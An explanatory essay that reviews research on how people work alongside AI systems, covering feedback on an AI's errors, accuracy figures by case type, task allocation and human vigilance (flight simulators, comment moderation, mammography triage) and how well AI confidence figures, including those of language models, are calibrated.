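The main advantage of case-by-case feedback is that it lets people work out where the AI fails. The doctoral dissertation *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) describes a game in which people chose in each round whether to accept an AI's recommendation about a simple object. In one version, the AI failed on small circles. One player soon learned to overrule it on small red circles but kept losing points on small blue ones. She took about 45 rounds to work out that the colour made no difference.

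She worked out when the AI made mistakes because the rule was simple. When the AI made mistakes on only one kind of object, the share of players who chose the best action rose towards 100 percent. When it also made random mistakes on other objects, the share stayed close to 50 percent. Teams also did worse when the objects had more features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. Forest photographs vary in light, distance, weather, season and much else, so a volunteer could take a long time to notice that the AI's mistakes depend on darkness.

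### Telling people where the AI is weak

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, spared people this search. They asked 272 people to judge from a short table of facts, such as age, education and working hours, whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year. Most of them had help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict which of the AI's answers would be wrong, then worked out how often the AI had been right in each group of cases the tree produced. One set of participants saw the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for the relevant group next to every answer, for example 80 percent overall and 82.5 percent for similar individuals.

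People without AI got 78.0 percent of the 40 paid questions right. Those who saw only the AI's answers got 79.0 percent, and those who were also told at the start that it was 80 percent accurate got 79.6 percent. Neither gain was significant. People who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases got 81.5 percent, which was significantly better than having no AI. A group that saw the AI's confidence in each answer also did significantly better than people without AI.

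Behzad and colleagues conclude that any level of information about the AI's performance improves results. That is too strong, because the 80 percent figure alone brought no clear gain. The similar-cases group did 2.5 points better than people who saw only the AI's answers, but with about 50 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random. The 80 percent figure may have had little to add because all participants found out after each answer whether they were right, and with only two possible answers, they could also tell whether the AI was right.

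Learning that the AI was 80 percent accurate raised people's odds of agreeing with it by about a third, almost equally for right and wrong answers. Seeing its accuracy on similar cases more than doubled the odds of accepting a right answer but did not detectably change the odds of accepting a wrong one. The second result looks like a gain in sensitivity, not just a shift in bias.

But the average for wrong answers combines two opposite effects. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight wrong answers so that half came with a figure below 80 percent, as a warning, and half with a reassuring figure above it. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answers, those who also saw the figures had 45 percent lower odds of accepting a wrong answer with a warning, and 88 percent higher odds of accepting one without. People used the figures sensibly, but the figures weren't good enough to identify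 every mistake. The forest volunteer would have the same problem, because 4 of the AI's 15 mistakes in every 100 photographs happen by day, when a figure of 95 percent gives her little reason to look again.

### One weight for every case

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) tested people who received almost complete and immediate feedback. The 89 participants each completed about a hundred rounds. In each round, they estimated the proportions of blue and orange pixels in a display, saw a machine's recommendation, gave a second estimate and then learned the true answer. The recommendations began within 1.5 percentage points of the truth, became much less accurate for 20 rounds, and then recovered.

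The table shows the average errors in percentage points and the average weight people put on the recommendation, on the same 0-to-1 scale as in the weight-guessing experiment. The last column gives the estimated weight that would have produced the smallest errors.

| Phase | Machine's error | Person's first error | Person's final error | Weight used | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.75 | 3.06 | 1.58 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
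| Degraded | 5.00 | 2.91 | 2.75 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Recovered | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

The estimates in the last column come from a standard formula for combining two independent, unbiased judgements:

best weight = (person's error variance) / (person's error variance + machine's error variance)

These figures are approximate because they are based on the assumption that people's errors follow a normal curve. Even so, people gave the machine close to the best weight when it was bad and far too little when it was good. With the good machine, their own estimates were about four times as far off as the machine's. They saw this repeatedly in the feedback but still gave the machine little more than half the weight, so their final estimates were about twice as far off as the machine's.

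Trust also didn't fully recover, even though people could see that the machine was accurate again. Love and colleagues suggest that this could happen without any grudge against machines. One large miss is enough to disprove the belief that a machine is always within 1.5 points. A close answer is much weaker evidence against the belief that it can be off by as much as 10, since such a machine will land within 1.5 points about 15 percent of the time by luck. This explains a delay of a few rounds but probably not a lasting loss, because three close answers in a row are about 300 times as likely from the accurate machine as from the degraded one, and the final phase lasted at least 25 rounds. People may have been guarding against another breakdown, which a good recent record can't rule out.

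The averaging in the paper's title refers to how people treated recommendations within a phase. Someone might give less weight to a recommendation far from her own estimate because she doubts the machine, or more weight because she doubts herself. The most common pattern was to move a constant fraction of the distance toward the recommendation, however large that distance was. This pattern best described 36 of the 89 people in both of the accurate phases, and 77 in at least one.

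If someone gives all of the AI's advice the same weight, an overall performance metric can persuade her to raise or lower that weight, but she will still apply the new one to good and bad advice alike. This did little harm in the pixel task, where nothing marked one recommendation as better than another. It does more harm at work if some cases are visibly harder for the AI, as with the sales forecasters who gave an algorithm the same weight whether or not they had private information. Suppose the forest volunteer has to count the deer in a herd and always takes the midpoint between her count and the AI's. Separate performance figures for day and night won't help her unless she starts to weight the AI's count differently by day and at night.

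### Late outcomes, unsuitable tests and new versions

Calculating an AI's accuracy requires knowing the right answers. Child protection offices wait two years for some of theirs, and some outcomes are never known. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether he would have come back for his trial, so a bail algorithm's accuracy can be measured only on the people whom judges released. In the forest project, an expert would have to keep identifying the animals in a sample of photographs for as long as the volunteer needed current figures.

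Small samples can mislead people about an AI's accuracy even when they learn the correct answers immediately. An AI that is right 80 percent of the time will get 14 or fewer of its first 20 cases right about one time in five, and Yin and colleagues warn that people may reject an accurate model after an unlucky start. Splitting the record by type of case makes the samples even smaller. About 10 of 50 forest photographs will have been taken at night. An AI that is right on 45 percent of night photographs will get at least 7 of those 10 right about one time in ten, and will then look as good as the volunteer. Behzad and colleagues could sort cases into fine groups because they had census records for nearly 200,000 people.

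A developer's test results are available from the start and draw on more cases, but those cases may differ from the user's. If the volunteer's cameras stand near a badger sett and half her photographs are taken at night, the AI that scored 85 percent in testing will be right 70 percent of the time, no more often than she is. The separate figures for day and night are more likely to hold at her site. If they do, she can go on accepting the day suggestions and doing the night photographs herself, and the team will be right 82.5 percent of the time.

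Both kinds of figure go out of date when the developer updates the AI. Bansal found that an update can raise an AI's accuracy and still make the team worse, by introducing errors in cases where users had learned to trust it. Suppose a new version is right on 90 percent of day photographs and 85 percent of night ones, which raises its overall accuracy from 85 to 89 percent. If the volunteer still accepts every day suggestion and does the night photographs herself, the team's accuracy falls from 90 to 86 percent. Even if she learns the new figures and accepts everything, the team reaches only 89 percent, because the old version was weak on night photographs, which she could do better herself.

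Developers can reduce this problem by penalising a new model during training for mistakes on cases that the old one got right, though Bansal found that this can make the new model somewhat less accurate. Otherwise the project needs new figures for every version. Until someone has checked enough night photographs, the volunteer is relying on the old version's track record.

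## Does dividing the work case by case keep people alert?

People who do an automated task by hand for ten minutes can get better at noticing when the automation fails. This result, from a flight simulation in the 1990s, is the best evidence that dynamic allocation keeps people alert. Most other research on dividing work shows that it can reduce workload, make the team more accurate or make people more willing to use an algorithm, all of which can happen without anyone becoming more vigilant.

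### Who moves the work?

Suppose a newspaper uses an AI to decide which readers' comments to publish, and a moderator works alongside it. Under adaptive allocation, the system moves work between them. It might take some comments from her queue when it gets too long, or send her the kinds of comment it most often gets wrong, such as sarcastic ones. Under adaptable allocation, she moves the work herself, perhaps by leaving comments on sports stories to the AI and keeping those on politics. A third arrangement lets her edit the AI's output. The AI scores each comment from 0 to 100 for abusiveness, and she can change the score before the software acts on it.

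She learns more about the AI's limits from some of these arrangements than from others. If a comment reaches her because the AI is bad at sarcasm, and she knows that rule, its arrival is a warning. If it reaches her because her queue is short, she learns only that she isn't busy. Adaptable allocation by itself gives her no new information, since she acts on what she already believes about the AI. She could, though, take back the sports pages for an afternoon and compare her decisions with the AI's. When she edits, she sees the score but no sign of whether it needs changing. A limit on her edits might mislead her, because a maximum change of two points suggests that the scores are never off by much.

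The objection that all this is task design rather than transparency is therefore right about sorting by workload and about editing, but wrong about sorting by difficulty under a known rule. Under such a rule, the moderator learns only that the AI is not reliable enough on a given comment, which is a crude form of confidence information. If that information is what makes her more careful, a label on the screen might have the same effect. Allocation itself helps keep people alert only if doing the work changes how they monitor the AI.

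### Ten minutes of manual control

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. During three 30-minute sessions of simulated flight, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while they monitored an automated system that handled the engine's status. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only those who had been monitoring poorly took it over. In the control groups, it stayed automated throughout.

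All the groups were bad at detecting failures during their first 40 minutes with the automation. Two of the groups then did the task manually for ten minutes, and both detected significantly more failures once the automation resumed.

The ten minutes gave people practice, a change from watching, and perhaps a reminder that engines can go wrong. Any of these could explain the improvement. If people just became more suspicious, they would also have raised more false alarms, and this would be a shift in bias rather than better sensitivity. A false alarm about an engine gauge may only require a second look, but a moderator who became more suspicious of everything the AI did would also overturn many of its good decisions.

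Returning work only to people who have stopped watching spares everyone else the extra work, but the system needs a way to detect who has stopped. In a simulator, researchers decide when the automation fails, so they can count the failures each person misses. To do the same, a newspaper would have to plant comments with known answers among those the AI has decided.

Returning a task to a person also uses up some of the time that automation was supposed to save. *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency* set out to study 5-minute returns to manual control, separated by about 20 minutes of automation. On that schedule, people would do the automated task themselves about a fifth of the time.

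### Too little work or too much?

Automating part of people's work can also help them notice changes. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, simulated a reconnaissance mission in which one person identified targets for a drone, directed a ground vehicle, answered radio messages and watched a map for units that changed position. Some people had software that identified the targets throughout. Others had adaptive software, which did this only when they were missing too many changes on the map. Both groups noticed more changes and had a lower workload than people without automation, and both benefits were larger with the adaptive software.

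In the 1996 experiment, people neglected a task because a machine was doing it, and giving it back to them helped. People in the 2009 experiment had too many tasks and neglected one of them, so relieving them of another helped. An adaptive system that detects only a drop in performance has no basis for choosing between these remedies. If the moderator misses a run of abusive comments that the AI let through, she may need to do more of its work for a while or have a shorter queue. The 2009 experiment is also less direct evidence about vigilance towards AI, because noticing that a unit has moved on a map is different from noticing that the software has misidentified a target.

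When people take a task back from automation, they have less attention for their other tasks. For his 2015 MIT thesis, *Analyzing the effects of dynamic task allocation on human-automation system performance*, Aaron Johnson tracked the gaze of twelve people in a lunar-landing simulator. When they switched from autopilot to manual control, the share of their attention on the main flying instrument rose by 14 percent, and the share on the instruments for their other tasks fell by 5 percent. He also found that researchers supported adaptive automation enthusiastically, but no civilian aerospace system in operation used it.

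*Teaming With Technology* (Jessica Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies that compared flexible (adaptive or adaptable) automation with fixed automation or manual work. With flexible automation, workload improved by 0.50 standard deviations, task performance by 0.35 and safety by 0.30 (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). The safety result means that a randomly chosen person with flexible automation would do better on safety than one without it about 58 times in 100.

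That safety figure combines detection of critical events, recovery from failures and general situational awareness, and some of the comparison groups had no automation to monitor. It is therefore only weak evidence that reallocation makes people check a machine more carefully. The benefits were largest when the system responded to the person's state, such as high workload, and smallest and least consistent when it responded to poor performance. People can find it frustrating when a system takes over after a small error they could have fixed themselves. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills in the long term, although preventing skill loss is one of the main reasons for giving them some of the work.

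### What the Army pilots understood

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report from November 2025, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues varied the handover of tasks separately from what the pilot could see. Twenty-four Army aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: tracking a target, responding to warning lights, tuning radios and balancing fuel tanks. The software estimated their workload from the tasks under way. It picked a task to automate when the estimate was too high and one to return to the pilot when the estimate was too low.

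Each pilot worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions. Handovers were either forced, meaning the software moved the task itself, or voluntary, meaning it suggested a handover that the pilot could ignore. A panel showing the workload estimate and the handover thresholds was either visible or hidden. The researchers deliberately made the automation imperfect, with a target score of 80 percent on three tasks and 85 percent on tracking.

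The table gives some of the average results. Comprehension covers questions about the wider situation, and projection covers questions about what would happen next. Both are scored from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Panel hidden, forced | Panel hidden, voluntary | Panel visible, forced | Panel visible, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
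| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Looking time on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Unless the published averages are wrong, the experiment by Vogl and colleagues gives little reason to hide the panel. Projection and multitasking efficiency were both better with the panel visible. Multitasking efficiency appears in the report with a minus sign because the researchers reversed the scale so that higher numbers mean more workload. The pilots' ratings of their workload after each block averaged about 61 out of 100 with or without the panel, although comprehension was somewhat lower with it. Vogl and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the panel raised workload and made pilots worse at multitasking and projection, and they recommend hiding it during demanding operations.

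The case for voluntary handovers is stronger, since comprehension was better with them whether or not the panel was visible. This may be partly because one of the questions asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and a pilot who has worked the switches herself is likely to remember. However, pilots were slightly worse at reporting the immediate state of the display, such as which lights were on, when handovers were voluntary.

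The report also attributes greater trust to voluntary handovers, mainly because pilots spent less time looking at tasks while those tasks were automated, including about half as much time on the fuel task. But the automation was designed to make mistakes, and a complacent operator would also look at it less. The pilots may have correctly judged that the fuel task needed little attention, or they may have stopped checking it. The experiment can't show which, because the researchers didn't measure how many of the automation's errors the pilots caught.

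The panel showed pilots why a task was being handed over, but not when the automation was likely to be wrong. Even with the panel visible, a handover indicated only that the pilot was busy or had time to spare. The experiment therefore didn't test the kind of allocation that would reveal an AI's limits.

### Does a little control make people vigilant?

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* describes three experiments in which people forecast real high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They saw nine facts about each student and could use a statistical model based on the same facts. They knew the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned more if their final forecasts were accurate.

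In the first two experiments, most people had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's for all 20 students. The researchers varied how much people could change the model's forecasts if they chose them. The table shows the share who chose the model's forecasts.

| Changes allowed | Laboratory experiment (288 people) | Online experiment (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
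| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each forecast | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each forecast | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each forecast | not tested | 68% |

People who could change the model's forecasts also ended up with more accurate forecasts. When the limit was two percentiles, their accuracy improved because fewer of them relied on their own forecasts, which were worse than the model's. They can't have achieved this by catching the model's mistakes. A perfect edit of that size would reduce a typical error from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles, and an edit in the wrong direction would increase it to 19.5. On average, they moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles.

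The third experiment, with 818 people, allows a more direct comparison. The researchers randomly assigned people to use the model's ten forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles or adjust them freely. Those who adjusted them freely made significantly larger errors than the unchanged model, while those with the 10-percentile limit did about as well as the model.

Everyone then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts. The average error was 24.5 percentiles for people who relied on themselves, 20.3 for those who adjusted the model freely, 17.9 for those who adjusted it within the limit and 18.2 for those who left it alone. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Because people chose their own method, the groups may also have differed in other ways. Still, there is no sign that people who adjusted the model's forecasts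 singled out the bad ones.

In this task, a little control led people to accept the model rather than stay vigilant. It also made some people willing to give up control altogether. For the second round, 30 percent of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. Part of that gap may come from feedback, because people who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own and never saw how inaccurate those forecasts would have been.

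The same effect occurs with human advice. In a further experiment, letting people change forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 percent, and the share who chose the algorithm's from 46 to 69 percent. So being able to edit a forecast doesn't seem to give people insight into how algorithms fail.

Acceptance was the right goal here because the model was better than its users and had the same information. Dietvorst and colleagues note that larger adjustments may improve accuracy when people know something important that the algorithm doesn't. Limits on adjustments also become dangerous if the software breaks, because they stop users from fully correcting bad scores. During the fault in Allegheny County, a caseworker who saw a 6 for a family that warranted a 19 could have raised it only to 8 if her office had allowed changes of at most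 two points.

### Sending people the cases they do better

"Learning to defer" is a form of adaptive allocation in which a system learns which cases to pass to a person. It sends a case to the person when

person's chance of being right − cost of her time > AI's chance of being right

The cost of the moderator's time on a case is expressed as a fraction of the value of a correct decision. If a correct decision is worth a dollar and a case takes five cents' worth of her time, the cost is 0.05. The AI's uncertainty alone isn't enough reason to send her a case. If the AI has a 65 percent chance of being right about a comment and she has a 60 percent chance, the comment should stay with the AI.

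Suppose the newspaper gets 1,000 comments, of which 700 are plain and 300 are sarcastic.

| Who decides | 700 plain comments | 300 sarcastic comments | Right decisions in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 679 (97%) | 195 (65%) | 874 (87.4%) |
| AI on plain comments, moderator on sarcastic ones | 679 (97%) | 240 (80%) | 919 (91.9%) |

Dividing the work produces 45 more correct decisions. The moderator is 15 percentage points more accurate than the AI on sarcastic comments, so giving her these comments is worthwhile if the time she spends on each is worth less than 0.15 of a correct decision. On plain comments, her time would have to be worth less than 0.03 of a correct decision, even if she made no mistakes.

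An online fact-checking experiment provides some support for dividing work this way. People put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with its full prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases.

However, the moderator sees only hard cases and never checks the other 700, so nobody notices the 21 that the AI gets wrong. On any one day, this may still be the best policy. The odds that the AI is right about a plain comment are about 32 to 1. Under the break-even condition, a moderator who is seven times as likely to reject a wrong decision as a right one would therefore do more harm than good by checking these comments.

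The danger is that the AI may get worse. Suppose readers adopt new slang and the AI's accuracy on plain comments drops to 90 percent. It now makes 70 mistakes on them instead of 21, and the team's accuracy falls to 87.0 percent, slightly below the AI's accuracy alone before the slang appeared. The moderator's queue looks the same as before. She may also misjudge the AI, because it would be wrong on 35 percent of the comments she sees but was wrong on only 12.6 percent of all comments before the change.

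Paying the moderator to check the plain comments would be expensive. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's finding that as AI becomes more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more costly to motivate people to oversee it. If a check exposes 70 percent of mistakes, the moderator has to check about 48 plain comments to find one mistake, but only about four sarcastic ones. This is a reason to use deferral as well as a warning about it, because deferral gives her the cases where her attention is most likely to make a difference.

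As a precaution that loses fewer right decisions, the team could mix a few plain comments into her queue at random. If she decides 35 of the 700 and gets 90 percent right, the team loses only two or three right decisions. An editor could then compare her decisions with what the AI would have done and settle the disagreements. The AI would normally be wrong on about one of the 35, and on three or four if its accuracy had dropped to 90 percent. One batch is too small to prove that its accuracy has changed, but several in a row could. The 1996 experiment suggests that these comments might also help her notice the AI's failures, though a few scattered cases may not have the same effect as ten minutes of continuous work.

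### Do people delegate well?

If the moderator chooses which comments to hand over to the AI, she needs to know what she is good at. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) found that people often don't know this. In the study, people and an AI classified images. When the AI passed work to people, the combination was more accurate than the AI alone, even if the people were poor at the task. When people decided what to pass to the AI, they gained nothing from delegating.

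People kept the wrong images because they misjudged their own abilities, not because of algorithm aversion. They appeared to value the AI's help and tried to follow a sensible strategy.

That judgement matters as much for the moderator as it did for the forest volunteer. If she is right on 90 percent of plain comments and 80 percent of sarcastic ones, the team gets 919 right when she keeps the 300 sarcastic comments, but about 873 when she keeps 300 at random.

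This is a serious problem for adaptable allocation, though the approach has other advantages. The Army pilots understood the situation better when they controlled the handovers, and Jessica Johnson cites experiments in which people under high stress used more active strategies and felt more confident when they could change the level of automation themselves. A reasonable compromise is for the system to propose a division of work and the person to approve it, as in the Army's voluntary condition. However, the proposal should depend on whether the person or the system is more likely to be right, and the Army's software considered only workload.

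### Triage in breast-cancer screening

Large trials in breast-cancer screening have tested dividing work by difficulty. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

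The researchers reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that the AI-supported procedure detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure. Radiologists made 44 percent fewer readings with AI support, and the share of women recalled because of a false alarm was almost the same.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. A follow-up in *The Lancet* in 2026 therefore counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that the new procedure was not meaningfully worse.

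Unlike in learning to defer, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and this difference matters for vigilance. The AI decided only how many radiologists would read each one. Sweden gave up part of the possible saving in work but kept a human check on the easy cases, which correspond to the newspaper's 700 plain comments.

A radiologist who sees a low score might still look less carefully. If that happened often, it didn't do enough harm to raise the number of cancers found between screenings above that in the standard group. But the trial introduced the triage, the scores and the marks together, so its good results could have come from radiologists paying closer attention to the difficult mammograms, or just from the AI pointing out cancers they would otherwise have missed.

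## Does it help when the AI says how sure it is?

Designers can show a person every case with the AI's confidence in each answer and let her decide which to check more closely, instead of choosing which cases she sees. This can improve the team's results only if the AI's confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong, and if she does better than the AI on the answers it is least sure of. Recent language models usually meet the first condition, although their confidence figures can be several times too high on hard tasks.

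### Where the figure comes from

Suppose an archivist sorts undated photographs into those taken before 1900 and those taken later, and an AI suggests an answer for each. If the AI is an image classifier, it gives each answer a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of an answer = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all the answers)

With scores of 2 for "before" and 0 for "later", the classifier picks "before" and gives it a probability of 88 percent, which many systems display as the AI's confidence. Scores of 4 and 0 would give the same answer a probability of 98 percent. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues point out in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) that neither number is guaranteed to match how often such answers are right. Developers can rescale all the probabilities with a single constant (temperature scaling)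 or train a second network to predict whether the classifier's answer is right.

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D. For an open question, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of "true".

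Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If the model answers "before 1900" in eight attempts out of ten, its confidence is 80 percent. This takes ten times the computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is is to ask it for a number or a description in words. This is possible even with commercial models whose makers don't reveal token probabilities, but the answer can be almost useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small language models state near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong, and that a measure based on token probabilities distinguishes right answers from wrong ones much better.

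A model may contain accurate information about how likely its answer is to be right even when the confidence it states is wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether its answer is right, but that its stated confidence depends on a separate, almost unrelated signal. When the researchers steered the second signal to match the first, the stated confidence became much better calibrated.

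### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the AI's answers into bins by confidence, such as 50 to 60 percent and 60 to 70 percent, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = sum over all bins of (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in a bin and n is the total. Suppose the archivist's AI gives 100 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 with 60 percent confidence and gets 65 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 points, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.125. A perfectly calibrated AI scores 0. The ECE depends on how researchers draw the bins, and it doesn't show whether the AI was too sure or not sure enough.

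An AI can also have a perfect ECE and be no help in finding mistakes. Suppose the archivist dates 80 percent of photographs correctly, whatever their kind, and two AIs each date 75 percent correctly and have an ECE of 0. The first AI always gives its confidence as 75 percent, so she has no reason to use it and stays at 80 percent. The second gives 95 percent confidence for half the photographs and 55 percent for the rest, and both figures are accurate. If she accepts its dates for the confident half and dates the others herself, she gets 87.5 percent right.

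Researchers measure this difference with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found that published values for language models on realistic factual questions were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Confidence is useful at that level, but many wrong answers still have higher confidence than some right ones. In one of the paper's examples, a model that cut its error rate from 25 to 5 percent by withholding its least confident answers would also withhold more than half of its right answers.

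The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence adds 0.81 to the sum before averaging, and a right one adds 0.01, so lower scores are better.

### What a wrong figure costs

In the earlier example, the AI dates 100 photographs with 90 percent confidence and gets 70 right. The archivist would get 80 right by herself. If she believes the AI's figure, she accepts all 100 answers and gets 10 fewer right than she would have alone. If the AI had accurately given its confidence as 70 percent, she would have known to rely on her own judgement. Underconfidence can do just as much harm. If the AI gives a figure of 70 percent but gets 90 right, she keeps her own answers and again gets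 10 fewer right than she could have.

An AI's overconfidence does no harm if it doesn't change the user's decision. If an AI claims to be 95 percent sure but is right 85 percent of the time, a user who is right less often than that should accept its answers anyway. A colleague who is right 90 percent of the time would get 5 more answers in 100 wrong if she believed the AI's figure and deferred to it. Overconfidence is therefore more dangerous for experts than for beginners, because experts' own judgement is more often the better choice.

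Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people use an AI's stated confidence. In their first experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 70 percent of the time for everyone, but its confidence averaged 60 percent for one group, 70 for another and 80 for a third. After ten practice photographs, participants said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident.

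Only 29 percent of people with the underconfident AI and 26 percent of those with the overconfident one chose the right description. There were three options, so guessing would have gotten a third right. They could hardly have done better, because nobody told them which answers were correct. Even with feedback, they would have needed about 80 answers to clearly distinguish a 10-point gap from luck.

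During the practice round of the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people how the AI was calibrated, gave them feedback after every photograph, and showed them the AI's overall accuracy at the end. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly. The table shows how often people in both experiments adopted the AI's advice on the next 30 photographs, and how many percentage points of accuracy they gained.

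| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no help | Accuracy gain, no help | Advice adopted, with help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 | 44.9% | 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 | 58.8% | 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 | 46.1% | 8.0 |

When people weren't told that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated, they relied on the figures it gave. They accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more right advice from the underconfident one, and both groups gained less than the group with the calibrated AI. Telling people about the miscalibration didn't clearly improve their results. Those with the overconfident AI then accepted wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often. They could have subtracted 10 points from each figure and treated the AI like the calibrated one, but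 they adopted its advice much less often than they would have with that adjustment.

The instructions may have contributed to this. Their example of overconfidence was an AI that claims to be 90 percent sure and is right 70 percent of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. But the instructions for the underconfident AI exaggerated in the other direction, and people who read them hardly became more willing to accept its advice. Li and colleagues suggest instead that distrust of the confidence figures spread to the answers. People who knew the figures were wrong rated the AI's predictions as less trustworthy, although the AI was as accurate as before.

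The researchers ran the two experiments one after the other, so they did not randomly assign people to receive help. "Calibrated" meant only that the AI's average confidence equalled its accuracy. The experiments therefore show that a confidence figure 10 points too high or too low does harm, but not how much people could gain from an AI that is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

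### How well calibrated are the newest models?

A language model's calibration depends heavily on the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gave several leading models short questions about charts and asked for their confidence. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling, give a probability for each, and then try to prove or disprove them. The main results cover the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open when the model made its forecasts.

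| Task | Model | Average confidence | Share right or solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts (Sánchez) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Reading charts (Sánchez) | Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Reading charts (Sánchez) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Open conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The model solved nine conjectures, but its forecasts implied it would solve about 54. Part of the gap arises because the model chose the conjectures it rated easiest, and such a list will include many that it overrated. Even so, Khaitan and colleagues found that its Brier score was worse than if it had answered 50 percent every time.

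The forecasts were still useful for choosing what to work on. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75 percent chance, and 5 of the other 70. Picking 17 conjectures at random would yield fewer than two solutions on average. The AUROC was 0.71, but that value is uncertain because there were only nine successes, several of which used the same method.

The contrast between charts and conjectures fits a pattern that psychologists have long known in people, who tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which they tested on six sets of questions. The models' confidence averaged 88 percent and their accuracy 79 percent, but they were underconfident on easy questions. Because confidence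 fell more slowly than accuracy as questions got harder, the confidence figures are most inflated on hard questions, where a user most needs a warning.

A model that reports its confidence well on one test may do badly on another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on spatial puzzles, arithmetic, exact words from books and facts that a model could only guess. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105, but one volunteer can't represent people in general. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) measured confidence during tasks with several steps, where the same Gemini model had a calibration error of 0.248, twice that of a smaller and less accurate model.

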